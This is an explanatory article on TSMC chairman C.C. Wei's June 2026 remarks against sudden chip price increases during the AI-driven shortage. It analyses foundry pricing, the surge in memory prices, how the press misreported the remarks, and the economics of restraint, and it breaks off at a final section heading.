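# TSMC's June 2026 pledge on chip prices during the AI chip shortage

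## How TSMC sells chip production, and the shortage of 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker and makes most of the advanced processors that train and run artificial intelligence. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that customers wanted more chips than the company could supply. At a shareholder meeting in Hsinchu, Taiwan, on 4 June 2026, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, nonetheless ruled out the abrupt price increases that makers of memory chips had pushed through. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram headlined its article *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals*, and much of the press took Wei's statement as a promise of stable prices. Within weeks there were reports that TSMC was negotiating increases for 2027. Judging whether those reports contradict Wei's statement requires some knowledge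 of how chip production is sold and what caused the shortage.

### Foundries, wafers and nodes

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Its customers are called design houses. Nvidia and AMD are the best known, and TSMC also makes chips designed by Apple and Google.

A foundry prints the same design many times over on a wafer, a silicon disc that in modern plants measures 300 millimetres across, and the disc is then ready for cutting into individual chips. TSMC prices most of its work by the wafer. What a customer pays for each usable chip therefore depends on how many fit on the disc and on the yield, meaning the share of them that work:

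cost per working chip = wafer price ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

A wafer holds roughly 600 phone processors of about 100 square millimetres each, but only about 60 large AI processors of about 800 square millimetres. If, for illustration, a wafer cost $20,000 and 80% of the chips on it worked, each working phone chip would cost about $42 and each working AI chip about $417. In practice the gap is wider, because a single defect ruins more silicon on a large chip than on a small one.

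A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Engineers name nodes in nanometres (nm), although the number stopped matching any physical feature of the chip long ago. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, a harder process and a more expensive wafer. TSMC calls 7nm and below "advanced" and everything older "mature". Advanced nodes brought in most of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and again in the third, according to the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*.

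| Share of TSMC's wafer revenue | Q2 2026 (TSMC) | Q3 2026 (黃) |
|---|---|---|
| 2nm | 3% | 8% |
| 3nm | 30% | 33% |
| 5nm | 33% | 28% |
| 7nm | 11% | 10% |
| Mature nodes | 23% | 21% |

TSMC also splits its sales by use. High-performance computing (HPC), its category for data-centre and other powerful processors, brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. AI accelerators are only part of HPC, so they account for less than 68% of revenue, but the figure does not show how much less.

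TSMC is by far the largest foundry. *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, put its market share at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung's foundry business and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* put TSMC at 73% in the first quarter. TSMC has a smaller share of a wider market that Counterpoint also tracks, which includes packaging companies. ICT Business' *Foundry 2.0 Revenue Rises 23 Percent in 1Q26* put that market at $86 billion for the first quarter, of which TSMC's revenue of nearly $35.9 billion would be about 42%. For a chip designer that needs a leading-edge processor, though, TSMC's share of the narrower market better reflects the available options.

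### From wafer to AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a cloud company's own chip. In the finished product, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit around the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. TSMC does not make this memory. Nearly all of it comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

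A separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the processor and memory, placing them side by side in one unit with very dense wiring between them. TSMC's main method is called CoWoS. The packages keep growing. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area of silicon at a time. According to 张 in *台积电法说会*, Wei told analysts in October that TSMC already mass-produces packages five times that area and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area.

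TSMC is paid for an accelerator's wafer and usually for its packaging, while other companies are paid for the memory. Any promise Wei makes about prices therefore covers only what TSMC charges. A shortage of wafers, packaging or memory is enough on its own to hold up the whole product.

### How TSMC and its customers settle prices

TSMC does not publish a price list. It negotiates prices confidentially with each customer, by node and volume, usually for the year ahead. Two companies may therefore pay different prices for wafers on the same node. Talks in the summer or autumn set the next year's prices, so news of an increase tends to surface months before customers pay it.

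Outsiders learn about TSMC's prices from leaks, mostly through the Taiwanese press and the supply chain, and from analysts' estimates. TSMC does disclose its revenue, margins and sales mix, but these are easy to misinterpret. The most common mistake is to treat a rise in the average selling price of a wafer as a price increase, when the average also rises if customers buy a larger share of expensive wafers. Suppose a foundry sells 50 older wafers at $10,000 and 50 newer ones at $20,000, for an average of $15,000. If it sells 40 and 60 the next quarter at the same prices, the average rises nearly 7%, to $16,000. TrendForce reported that TSMC's average price rose in the second quarter of 2026, but 2nm wafers also first contributed revenue that quarter. Some of the rise, perhaps all of it, could come from the change in mix.

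### What ran short, and why new plants take years

"Restrictions are everywhere," Wei said in June, according to Wang, adding that the growth of AI had caught the entire supply chain unprepared. The main problem was advanced wafers. TrendForce found that customers had booked all of TSMC's 5/4nm and 3nm capacity in the second quarter. How far demand exceeded supply is less certain. On TSMC's July call, Deutsche Bank analyst Robert Sanders said listeners were assuming that demand for 3nm and below was 30% to 50% more than the company could make, and asked whether the true gap was much larger. Wei said the gap was very big but gave no number.

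Packaging was at least as tight. Wei said on the same call that TSMC's packaging capacity was now limiting its customers' growth. He welcomed a competing method from Intel, since chips packaged elsewhere still begin as TSMC wafers. Machines for testing finished chips were scarce too. The shortage also reached some chips made on mature nodes. AI data centres need large numbers of power-management chips, which foundries make on technology as old as 90nm and 0.18 micron. Sensors were short for a similar reason. Wei saw no great shortage elsewhere at the mature nodes, where weak demand for consumer goods held orders down.

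TSMC's executives have given conflicting accounts of whether it can get enough manufacturing equipment. According to Wang, Wei said in June that TSMC could not get enough tools for making advanced chips and that the toolmakers blamed missing components from their own suppliers. Six weeks later Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, told investors that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it arranges capacity with toolmakers well in advance. Both accounts could be true if TSMC's plans already allowed for late deliveries. Wei conceded on the July call that TSMC was paying inflated prices for tools.

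TSMC cannot add capacity quickly just by spending more. Developing a new node, building plants for it and raising output to high volume now takes five to seven years, Wei said in July. Adding a plant for an existing node is faster, but still slow for a buyer who needs chips now. In October TSMC announced an additional 3nm plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, 张 reported. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement. The second plant in Arizona, already built and receiving its equipment, was due to start production in the third quarter of 2027, ahead of the original schedule. Slow permits and a lack of construction workers have hampered the American projects, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

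Meanwhile, TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way and was increasing output at its existing plants. It converted 5nm tools to 3nm work, shifted production among 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines, and raised each plant's wafer output. These measures increase supply sooner than new plants do, but they rely on a fixed number of machines, and a tool converted to 3nm no longer adds to the supply of 5nm wafers.

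Wei's forecasts of how long the shortage would last were imprecise. In June Wei expected supply and demand to balance eventually, because companies in the supply chain "do not want to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year". On TSMC's July call Wei forecast very strong demand until "probably 2029, 2030", with a possible dip in between. When Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether TSMC would still be short of supply at the end of 2027, Wei answered with the same demand forecast and gave no date for when supply would catch up.

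Buyers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more chips than they need. Wei allowed for this when telling analysts that every customer tells the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to buildings and racks, to make sure that its chips do not end up in storage. The shortage was real, since the production lines were full, but it was probably smaller than customers' requests suggested.

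### The memory price surge

The same boom directly raised memory prices. Large buyers of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in servers, computers and phones, typically renegotiate their contract prices every quarter. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reported that these prices rose by about 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, and forecast a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second. At those rates, memory that cost $100 in late 2025 would cost $305 to $323 by the second quarter of 2026.

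The second step was a forecast, but the outcome fits it. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that DRAM makers' revenue rose 59.5% in the second quarter, while they had little extra memory to ship. Samsung's DRAM revenue went from $37.3 billion to $61.0 billion in three months. Growth then slowed. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 13% to 18% for the third quarter, as makers of computers and phones reached the limit of what they could afford.

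Demand and supply both pushed memory prices up. Cloud companies were turning from training AI models to running them for users, which takes many general-purpose servers as well as specialised ones, and each of those servers needs ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) describes how suppliers moved capacity towards HBM and server memory and cut shipments to computer makers. Suppliers held almost no inventory, and new factory space would take years. The cloud companies accepted the higher prices, and other customers followed to avoid losing their supply.

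The memory makers have made very large profits as a result. Wei put their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of production, at 80% in June and 86% in July. TSMC's own was 67.7% in the second quarter. Wei's figures are best taken as a rough indication, because he runs a competitor of Samsung and was drawing a contrast, and the figures don't come from any memory maker's accounts. In its *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, the research firm TechInsights forecasts that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

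### Why memory reprices faster than foundry work

DRAM follows common industry standards, so a server maker can switch suppliers after fairly modest testing. Because the chips are nearly interchangeable, they have something close to a market price, which in a shortage moves towards what the most eager buyer will pay. Contracts are short, so prices can change quickly. In mid-May 2026 suppliers were still settling phone-memory prices for the quarter that had begun on 1 April, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). Samsung appeared to want the whole increase in one step, while SK hynix appeared to be raising prices gradually. Even so, the estimated rise for one older type of phone memory was at least 70% to 75% in the quarter.

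Foundry work has no equivalent of that market. A design house designs a chip for one foundry's node and cannot take the same design to Samsung or Intel without reworking much of it. Wei told analysts in July that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven" and that it takes about five years to go from choosing a technology to volume production. Because prices are agreed for a year and customers have no rival quote for the same wafer, a foundry facing a sudden shortage first decides which customers get the scarce capacity. Customers would still have to accept a steep price increase if TSMC insisted on one, because they cannot leave for years.

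The type of contract seems to matter as much as the type of product. The same three companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM, and both were sold in the same shortage, but HBM goes largely to a handful of accelerator designers on longer terms. TrendForce noted that HBM contract prices were declining in 2026 while those of ordinary DRAM almost doubled in a single quarter. The average price at SK hynix, which ships the largest proportion of HBM, rose less than it otherwise would have, and TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* later attributed the company's slower price growth to its long-term contracts. The several-fold increases that Wei contrasted with TSMC's conduct therefore happened mainly in ordinary DRAM, rather than in the memory that goes into AI accelerators alongside TSMC's processors.

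## What C.C. Wei said about prices on 4 June 2026

Wei spoke about prices twice that day, first at the shareholders' meeting in a Hsinchu hotel and then to reporters afterward. Many articles combined the two sets of remarks. There appears to be no public recording or transcript of either session, so the wording has to come from journalists' accounts. The fullest quotation from the meeting is in Chinese. The English quotations seem to be translations, and they differ in small ways that matter here.

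### The answer in the shareholders' meeting

The Taiwanese technology site TechNews listed foundry prices among the subjects shareholders raised. Money Weekly (2026), in *魏哲家大談記憶體 提及突然拉漲不能長久！*, described the meeting as the market's most important guide to, among other things, TSMC's prices for advanced nodes in the second half of the year.

Asked whether TSMC could raise prices for customers, Wei replied, "I'd like to do that … we still need to make money," according to Wen-Yee Lee's report for Reuters. Wei then said, "We don't want to suddenly raise prices like memory companies do," called such increases unsustainable and added, "We're not that kind of company."

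Money Weekly printed a longer quotation in Chinese. Wei said that TSMC regards its customers as partners, that making money is still making money, and that partners are still partners. He then said not to suddenly do what the memory companies did, shooting a hand upwards as he spoke. "That can't last," he said, then added that he wasn't criticising anyone, and the room laughed.

The two versions agree on the substance. The Chinese quotation lacks "I'd like to do that", but it may start later in the answer. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026) reports that Wei said he would of course be willing to raise prices, but its article came out a day later and could be a translation of Reuters back into Chinese. Lee's report is therefore the main evidence that Wei said "I'd like to do that".

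Lee's translation has "don't want to", and the Chinese is closer to "let's not". Neither is a flat "we will not". Wei was explaining to shareholders, who stand to gain from higher prices, why TSMC would pass up some of the money it could make from a shortage, rather than giving customers an assurance.

### What Wei told reporters afterwards

Wei was firmer with the press. A fuller Reuters report, carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, quotes him on the memory makers: "I envy their 80% gross margins, but I would never do that." *魏哲家：羨慕記憶體廠毛利率80％太甜了 台積電不會突然漲價* (洪, 2026), which the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times published online that afternoon, reports Wei as saying that TSMC wants to be a reliable supplier and will not suddenly raise prices as the memory companies did. He said that trust between TSMC and its customers means not suddenly raising prices fourfold.

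In English, it is unclear whether Wei meant that TSMC would "never" earn an 80% margin or never raise prices the way memory makers had. The Liberty Times account mostly resolves this. Wei called the 80% margin "too sweet" and unrealistic. He said TSMC would also take it as a target, but that its real goal was to stay in business for the long term. He was therefore ruling out the memory makers' way of raising prices, but not higher margins.

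Wei's number is ambiguous, because in everyday Chinese, raising a price "four times" can mean raising it to four times its old level or by four times that level. A $20,000 wafer would cost $80,000 in the first case and $100,000 in the second. Nikkei Asia's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* used the second meaning and quoted Wei as refusing "all of a sudden 400% hikes in the short term". Memory contract prices had roughly tripled since late 2025, so Wei was either speaking loosely or counting from an earlier low. The difference hardly affects a judgement of TSMC, because nobody had suggested that it would raise prices by either amount.

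Central News Agency's *TSMC's Wei* (2026) goes further than the other accounts. In it, Wei tells reporters that TSMC wants to raise prices and is working on it. He says wafer prices are meant to recover the value TSMC deserves, and he credits employees with lifting its gross margin from over 40% to over 60%. He says all this before adding that TSMC will not suddenly raise prices fourfold.

Taken literally, this would mean that Wei announced price increases in the same conversation that much of the press reported as a promise not to make any. But the English text is a machine translation. The headline of the agency's Chinese original mentions only the refusal to raise prices suddenly, and the Liberty Times account of the same session doesn't include "working on it". The phrase could also mean that talks with customers were under way, or just that TSMC was trying. It is a lead, but too weak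 to show that negotiations had begun by 4 June. The other half of the sentence, that TSMC wanted higher prices, is much better supported because it matches what Lee quoted from the meeting.

### Opposite headlines from the same remarks

Newspapers that used the same Reuters story stressed Wei's wish for higher prices. The Manila Times reported in the headline of *TSMC boss bets big on AI growth* (2026) that he would "like" to hike chip prices. Turkey's Daily Sabah wrote that he had signalled interest in higher prices. Kuai Keji went furthest, writing in its headline that Wei was hinting at an imminent increase.

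Other reports said that Wei had refused to raise prices. LatestLY's *TSMC CEO C C Wei Rejects RAM Pricing Tactics Amid AI Boom* reported that he had reaffirmed a "commitment to stable costs". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time …’* reported that he would "keep prices stable, refrain from implementing price hikes".

Wei's answer had two parts, and most headlines kept only one. Those that kept his remark about not raising prices left out the word "suddenly", which turned a refusal to raise prices abruptly into a refusal to raise them at all. The DIGITIMES headline *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026) came closer to his meaning. In it, Wei guarantees not to raise prices recklessly, which leaves room for considered increases, although "guarantees" is stronger than anything in his reported words. Cabili (2026), in *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply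 for years*, included both parts of the answer and identified which remark Wei had made to reporters.

Some journalists did not mention prices. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%* (2026), from the Central News Agency, covers the meeting's discussion of dividends, investment and Taiwan's birth rate, but not prices. Wang's report on the news conference for the Taipei Times contains no pricing pledge, and neither does Wu's *TSMC CEO warns chip supply won’t meet AI-fuelled demand for years* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg story. A price freeze during a shortage would have been the main news of the day, so its absence from these experienced reporters' stories suggests they did not hear one announced.

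### Where "stable prices" came from

The phrase seems to have started with a paraphrase by Bloomberg. Rautmare (2026), in *TSM Stock Slips Premarket Today*, summarised a Bloomberg report on 4 June and wrote that TSMC would refrain from suddenly raising prices "to maintain a stable business". The Tom's Hardware article, which also relied on Bloomberg, similarly said that Wei would avoid sudden increases "to ensure business stability". Both texts refer to a stable business, but the Tom's Hardware headline applied the word to prices.

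Other outlets either copied this mistake or made it independently. The trade publication All About Industries opened by saying that TSMC "wants to keep prices stable", but further down reported only that Wei wanted to avoid sudden increases to ensure business stability. Its wording is so close to that of Tom's Hardware that it probably came from there. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram described Wei's policy as "steady pricing". On 7 June, LatestLY used the phrase "stable costs" above an article that mentions only avoiding steep increases.

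Taiwanese journalists also used the word "stable", but about TSMC's relationships with customers. TechNews's report on Wei's pricing remarks paraphrased him as saying that TSMC has to make money but that stable partnerships are the foundation of a lasting business. Money Weekly wrote of stable and sustainable development that benefits both sides. Wei may well have said "stable" that day, but none of the reports that quote him directly, in either language, says he promised stable prices.

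### The broad and narrow readings

People have since read the pledge in two ways. Some take it broadly, as a promise not to raise prices at all, while others think TSMC ruled out only sudden or several-fold increases and left itself free to raise prices in other ways. Most increases a foundry might realistically make would break the broad promise but not the narrow one.

| Possible move | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
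|---|---|---|
| 10% increase in the yearly price talks | Broken | Kept |
| 15% increase on one node in mid-year | Broken | Arguable |
| Surcharge on wafers beyond the agreed volume | Broken, unless "prices" means base prices only | Kept, if customers know before they order |
| Doubling within a quarter | Broken | Broken |
| Fourfold jump | Broken | Broken |

The mid-year increase is the hardest to judge against the pledge. The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises* mentions a TrendForce report from May that TSMC was considering a 15% increase on 3nm wafers for the second half of 2026. "Suddenly" can refer to the size of an increase or to how little warning customers get. An increase of 15% is small next to Wei's chosen comparison, memory prices, which almost doubled in one quarter. But a design house that had budgeted on one price for the whole year could fairly call any change in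 July sudden. Whether such an increase broke the narrow pledge would depend on how much notice TSMC gave and whether the increase applied to orders already placed.

A surcharge is more consistent with what Wei said because it leaves the base price unchanged. If a customer has agreed to buy 10,000 wafers at $20,000 each and then orders 2,000 more at a 10% surcharge, the additional wafers cost $22,000 each, and the average price per wafer rises by less than 2%, to about $20,333. The customer still pays more because of the shortage, so anyone who took Wei to have promised unchanged prices would have reason to complain.

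Read narrowly, the pledge limits how fast prices rise but not how high they can go. If prices rose 10% a year, a wafer would cost 46% more after four years and about four times as much after fifteen, without any sudden increase.

Wei's reported words support the narrow reading. He said he would like to raise prices, and every refusal that journalists quoted or paraphrased in detail was about sudden or very large increases. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said much the same to the BBC soon after the meeting. According to PC Gamer's *The BBC quizzed chip maker TSMC on the possibility of increased prices*, when the broadcaster asked whether TSMC was likely to raise its prices for customers, Huang answered, "We don't increase the price suddenly, four fold, five fold." The BBC's article, which MyJoyOnline republished, noted that TSMC had not ruled out price rises and that inflation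 was pushing up its costs.

PC Gamer's writer wondered about a twofold or threefold increase. If fourfold is the limit, the pledge rules out almost nothing a foundry would try. The word "suddenly" is more useful, since a doubling within a quarter would plainly be sudden, but neither Wei nor Huang explained how fast or how large an increase would have to be to count as sudden.

### A remark with no terms attached

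TSMC's official record of the meeting does not mention prices. The notice from TSMC (2026) and the company's Chinese-language notice both list two resolutions, in which shareholders acknowledged the 2025 business report and financial statements and approved amendments to the articles of incorporation. Shareholders did not vote on a pricing policy, and Wei made his remarks in spoken answers to questions.

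Wei does not give a percentage that TSMC would not exceed in practice, or an end date for the policy, in any of the accounts. He also does not say which nodes it covers or whether it extends to advanced packaging. According to the Liberty Times, he told reporters he hoped TSMC's chairman could say the same thing in 10, 20 or 30 years, which is the closest he came to saying how long the policy would last.

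Wei was more specific on other subjects that day. Focus Taiwan reported that he put 2026 capital spending near the top of a range of $52 billion to $56 billion and expected employee profit-sharing to rise by more than 30%. He also repeated a promise that dividends would grow faster than inflation. Anyone can check these statements against TSMC's accounts and the official inflation rate. He gave no similar benchmark for prices, and outsiders would have trouble checking one because TSMC keeps its prices confidential.

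The remark also has no evident legal force. Each customer's price depends on its own contract with TSMC, and Wei's answer to a shareholder's question in Hsinchu does not become part of that contract. If TSMC quoted a design house a higher price for 2027, the design house could not hold TSMC to the old price unless its contract already capped the increase.

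## Why TSMC says it will not charge what the shortage would allow

No contract binds TSMC to Wei's remark, so the pledge depends on the company's own reasons for keeping it. Wei gave those reasons most fully on TSMC's earnings call of 16 July 2026, after JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan asked about profitability. Hariharan argued that leading-edge foundries should earn more than memory makers in the long run because they have fewer competitors. TSMC was also no longer the most profitable chip manufacturer, so Hariharan suggested that it faced less pressure than it had a year earlier in trying to capture more of the value it creates.

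Wei said of TSMC's gross margin, "The higher, the better, of course," but added that its customers have to succeed and that he did not want to "squeeze them out from the market". He said customers also trust TSMC not to raise prices suddenly. He would like a fourfold or fivefold increase, but said customers could not survive one. TSMC instead wants a margin that is "enough for our long-term sustaining expansion", which he said benefits customers too.

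TSMC's executives had been telling investors the same thing since at least the start of the year, even though investors would have gained from higher prices. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that pricing would "remain strategic, not opportunistic". In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether profits fully reflected TSMC's value. Wei answered that customers are partners and that TSMC does not change its prices "dramatically".

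### Trust, survival and a margin that is "enough"

TSMC benefits commercially from its customers' trust. Wei said in January that customers now start working with the company at least two to three years before production. They commit to a node before they know what its wafers will cost in the year they need them. This exposes them to what economists call the hold-up problem, in which a company makes an investment that only works with one partner, and that partner can then demand better terms. A foundry known for not making such demands can persuade customers to commit without lining up a second supplier. TSMC takes a similar risk when it builds plants based on customers' forecasts, and it needs those customers to stay when demand falls.

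That is a good reason to avoid surprising customers but a weaker one for keeping prices low, since customers can plan for a high price if they know about it two years ahead.

A fourfold price increase would be much harder for phone makers to survive than for makers of AI accelerators. If the price of an illustrative $20,000 wafer quadrupled, a phone processor would cost about $167 instead of $42, and a large AI processor about $1,667 instead of $417. The extra $125 could wipe out the profit on a mid-priced phone. Accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so their makers could more easily absorb an extra $1,250, or $2,500 for an accelerator with two such processors.

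Rising memory prices have had a similarly uneven effect. Wei said in April that they had softened demand for PCs and phones somewhat, although high-end phones were doing well. In July he said rising component prices were still hurting price-sensitive markets. AI demand kept growing throughout. Wei told investors in January that the cloud companies that buy most of the accelerators "are very rich", having checked their finances.

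Customers' survival is therefore a good reason to limit price increases for phone makers, but not for Nvidia. TSMC negotiates with each customer separately, so it could charge AI companies far more without raising prices for its other customers. It already seems to vary its increases on a small scale. TechNews 科技新報's *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026), citing a Nikkei report, describes increases for 2027 that differ by customer and product.

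TSMC says its margins need only be high enough to pay for expansion, and they have been more than high enough for some time. In 2025 its operations brought in 2.3 trillion Taiwan dollars in cash, and it spent 1.3 trillion on plants and equipment. In the first nine months of 2026 it brought in about 2.4 trillion and spent 1.3 trillion, according to TSMC's figures for the first two quarters and 张's *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%* for the third. Capital spending is going to rise, and 张 cites an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with UBS at $90 billion. But operating cash flow in the third quarter was about $29 billion. At that rate, a full year would bring in $116 billion, enough to cover either forecast without a price increase.

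TSMC has not set an upper limit on "enough" either. Its long-term goal, which Huang announced in January, is a gross margin of 56% "and higher", and the company was already well above that in 2026. Huang justified the goal by pointing to costs. Building capacity for a given number of wafers takes substantially more capital at 2nm than at 3nm, and will take still more at the next node, A14. These rising costs give TSMC an argument for raising prices steadily. 中央社's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026) attributes the increases reported for 2027 to the same kinds of cost, namely materials, equipment and overseas plants.

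TSMC also profits from the shortage without raising prices. In January Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated that its average wafer price had risen about 20% in each of the previous two years, partly because customers were buying more advanced wafers. Huang replied that in the last few years gains from pricing had only covered inflation in tools, materials and labour. He credited the higher margins to full plants and to getting more wafers out of each plant. Outsiders cannot verify how much each factor contributed, but full plants do raise margins, because much of a chip plant's cost is fixed and each additional wafer spreads that cost more thinly.

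### Why an angry customer leaves late

A chip design company unhappy with a price increase would need years to move its products to another foundry. Wei said in January that customers take two to three years to learn a new technology well enough to design a product for it, and another one to two years to bring the product to high-volume production.

If TSMC had imposed a steep price increase in mid-2026, a customer with a processor about to enter production would have paid it, because a delay would have cost more than the wafers. The customer would probably have paid again in 2027 and 2028 for designs already under way. The damage to TSMC would have come later, when the customer chose a foundry for its next generation of chips. By then TSMC would have booked the extra profit, and nobody could have said for certain that the price increase had caused the loss of business.

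Rivals need about as long to prepare. Wei said in April that a new plant takes two to three years to build and one to two more to reach full output. In July he acknowledged his competitors' money and government support, but said that winning business depends on technology, manufacturing and customers' trust, and that there is "no shortcut". Samsung and Intel therefore could not take on many of TSMC's customers in 2027, but they might by 2030 if enough customers had promised them orders in the meantime.

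### A worked example

A hypothetical foundry sells $100 billion of wafers a year at an operating margin of 60%, close to TSMC's 60.3% in the second quarter. It raises prices by 50% for one year. Its customers cannot leave yet and its lines are full, so it sells the same number of wafers and earns an extra $50 billion. The next year it goes back to the old price, but some customers have already decided to move designs to Samsung or Intel, and the foundry loses their business from the fourth year to the eighth.

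If every customer left, the foundry would lose $60 billion of profit a year for five years. Later money is worth less than money now. Discounted at 10% a year, those five years of profit are worth about $188 billion in the year of the increase. The share of business the foundry can afford to lose is then:

break-even share = extra profit ÷ present value of the profit at risk = $50 billion ÷ $188 billion ≈ 27%

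The foundry earns more by raising prices than by leaving them alone only if customers take away less than 27% of the business. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and each row below changes only one of them.

| Assumption | Break-even share of lost business |
|---|---|
| 50% increase, business lost in years 4 to 8 | 27% |
| Business lost in years 6 to 10 instead | 32% |
| Customers stay away for ten years instead of five | 16% |
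| Business doubles in size before customers leave | 13% |
| Foundry resells half of the freed capacity | 53% |
| 10% increase for one year | 5% |
| Fourfold price for one year | Over 100% |

Growth probably matters most for TSMC. In January Wei forecast revenue growth approaching 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, which would nearly double sales in three years. If a customer leaves, TSMC loses that customer's larger future orders, and counting them lowers the break-even share to about 13%. The example also ignores idle plants, which TSMC would still have to pay for, so a lost order would cost it more than the average profit on that order.

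The shortage makes losing customers less of a threat to TSMC. If others are queuing for every wafer, TSMC can resell what departing customers give up and loses little. It would worry much about departures only if it expected the queue to disappear, and Wei has said he does not know whether demand will dip before 2030.

Losing 27% of its business would reduce TSMC's share of the foundry market by almost 20 percentage points, more than three times the share Samsung held in the second quarter of 2026. Even a 13% loss would be about one and a half times Samsung's share. Rivals could not take on that much work without building several new plants, so a single 50% price increase might well have been profitable.

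Wei's argument about trust works less well for a fourfold price. The foundry would earn an extra $300 billion in one year, more than all the profit at risk afterwards, so the increase would pay even if every customer left. If customers never came back, the foundry would still break even with about 60% of them leaving. But this calculation assumes that customers would go on buying the same number of wafers, and many could not afford to, as the phone processor shows. Fear of losing customers later can therefore restrain a foundry from moderately steep increases, but the limit on extreme ones is what customers can pay.

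For a 10% increase the break-even share is only 5%, but few companies would redesign a processor to avoid one year of slightly more expensive wafers. Customers will probably accept a 10% increase but start looking elsewhere at 50%. If so, a foundry earns more from a series of modest increases than from one large one, which fits the narrow reading of the pledge.

### Other explanations for the restraint

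TSMC may also be holding back for a reason Wei did not give, which is that its largest customers are too important to offend. On the July call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said that TSMC's exposure to its top five customers was becoming larger than ever. Wei said this did not worry him and pointed to the many new companies in AI. A very large customer cannot move its current chip, but it can threaten to place the next one elsewhere, and TSMC relies on large early orders to fill a new node. The price differences that TechNews 科技新報 describes could come from such bargaining, although differences between products would also produce them. In the autumn of 2026 the advantage seemed to lie with TSMC. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply-chain sources heard the October earnings call as an increasingly open assertion of the company's bargaining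 power.

There is more evidence that TSMC worries about strengthening its competitors. Every order that Samsung or Intel wins helps pay for its next plant and gives it practice. On the April call, analysts mentioned Tesla's deals with Samsung, an AI processor that Nvidia acquired and Samsung still makes, and Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to manufacture chips. Wei said on that call that TSMC plans its capacity around customers' demand, not competitors, but in July he said that it considers the competition every time, and "that's number one". By October, 张 reports, he was saying that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others, and the company was discussing using Terafab's capacity on condition that TSMC ran the plant.

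That explains why TSMC is building so fast, but it explains less about its prices. Hariharan suggested in April that customers had gone to Samsung mostly because TSMC was full. If so, a low price would not have kept them. The most direct evidence that price matters too is a Korean press report relayed by 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026). It describes some customers looking for other suppliers because of rising costs and the risk of relying on one company, and names Qualcomm and AMD among the design houses facing those pressures. The report is second-hand and relies on unnamed industry sources. It also mentions customers who could not get more wafers, so it does not separate the effect of price from that of the shortage.

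TSMC may also be cautious for political reasons. The US government supports Intel, and TSMC depends on federal, state and city authorities for its expansion in Arizona, where it raised its planned investment to $265 billion in July. A sudden price increase by a Taiwanese company with over 70% of the foundry market would give Washington another argument for steering American customers to Intel. Competition law may matter too. US law does not generally forbid a dominant company from charging high prices, but the European Union and Taiwan both have rules against unfair pricing by dominant companies. Wei and Huang did not mention regulators when they explained TSMC's prices on the January, April and July calls, but a company worried about an investigation would be unlikely to tell investors. The political explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

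Finally, TSMC may not want to make AI computing so expensive that demand weakens before its new plants open. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because TSMC was about to spend more than $50 billion on the assumption that it was. Higher wafer prices would probably add only a little to that risk, because AI companies kept ordering while memory prices tripled, and the processor is a small part of a data centre's cost. TSMC would have a stronger reason to hold prices down if cloud companies started to cut their spending.

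### The case for charging more

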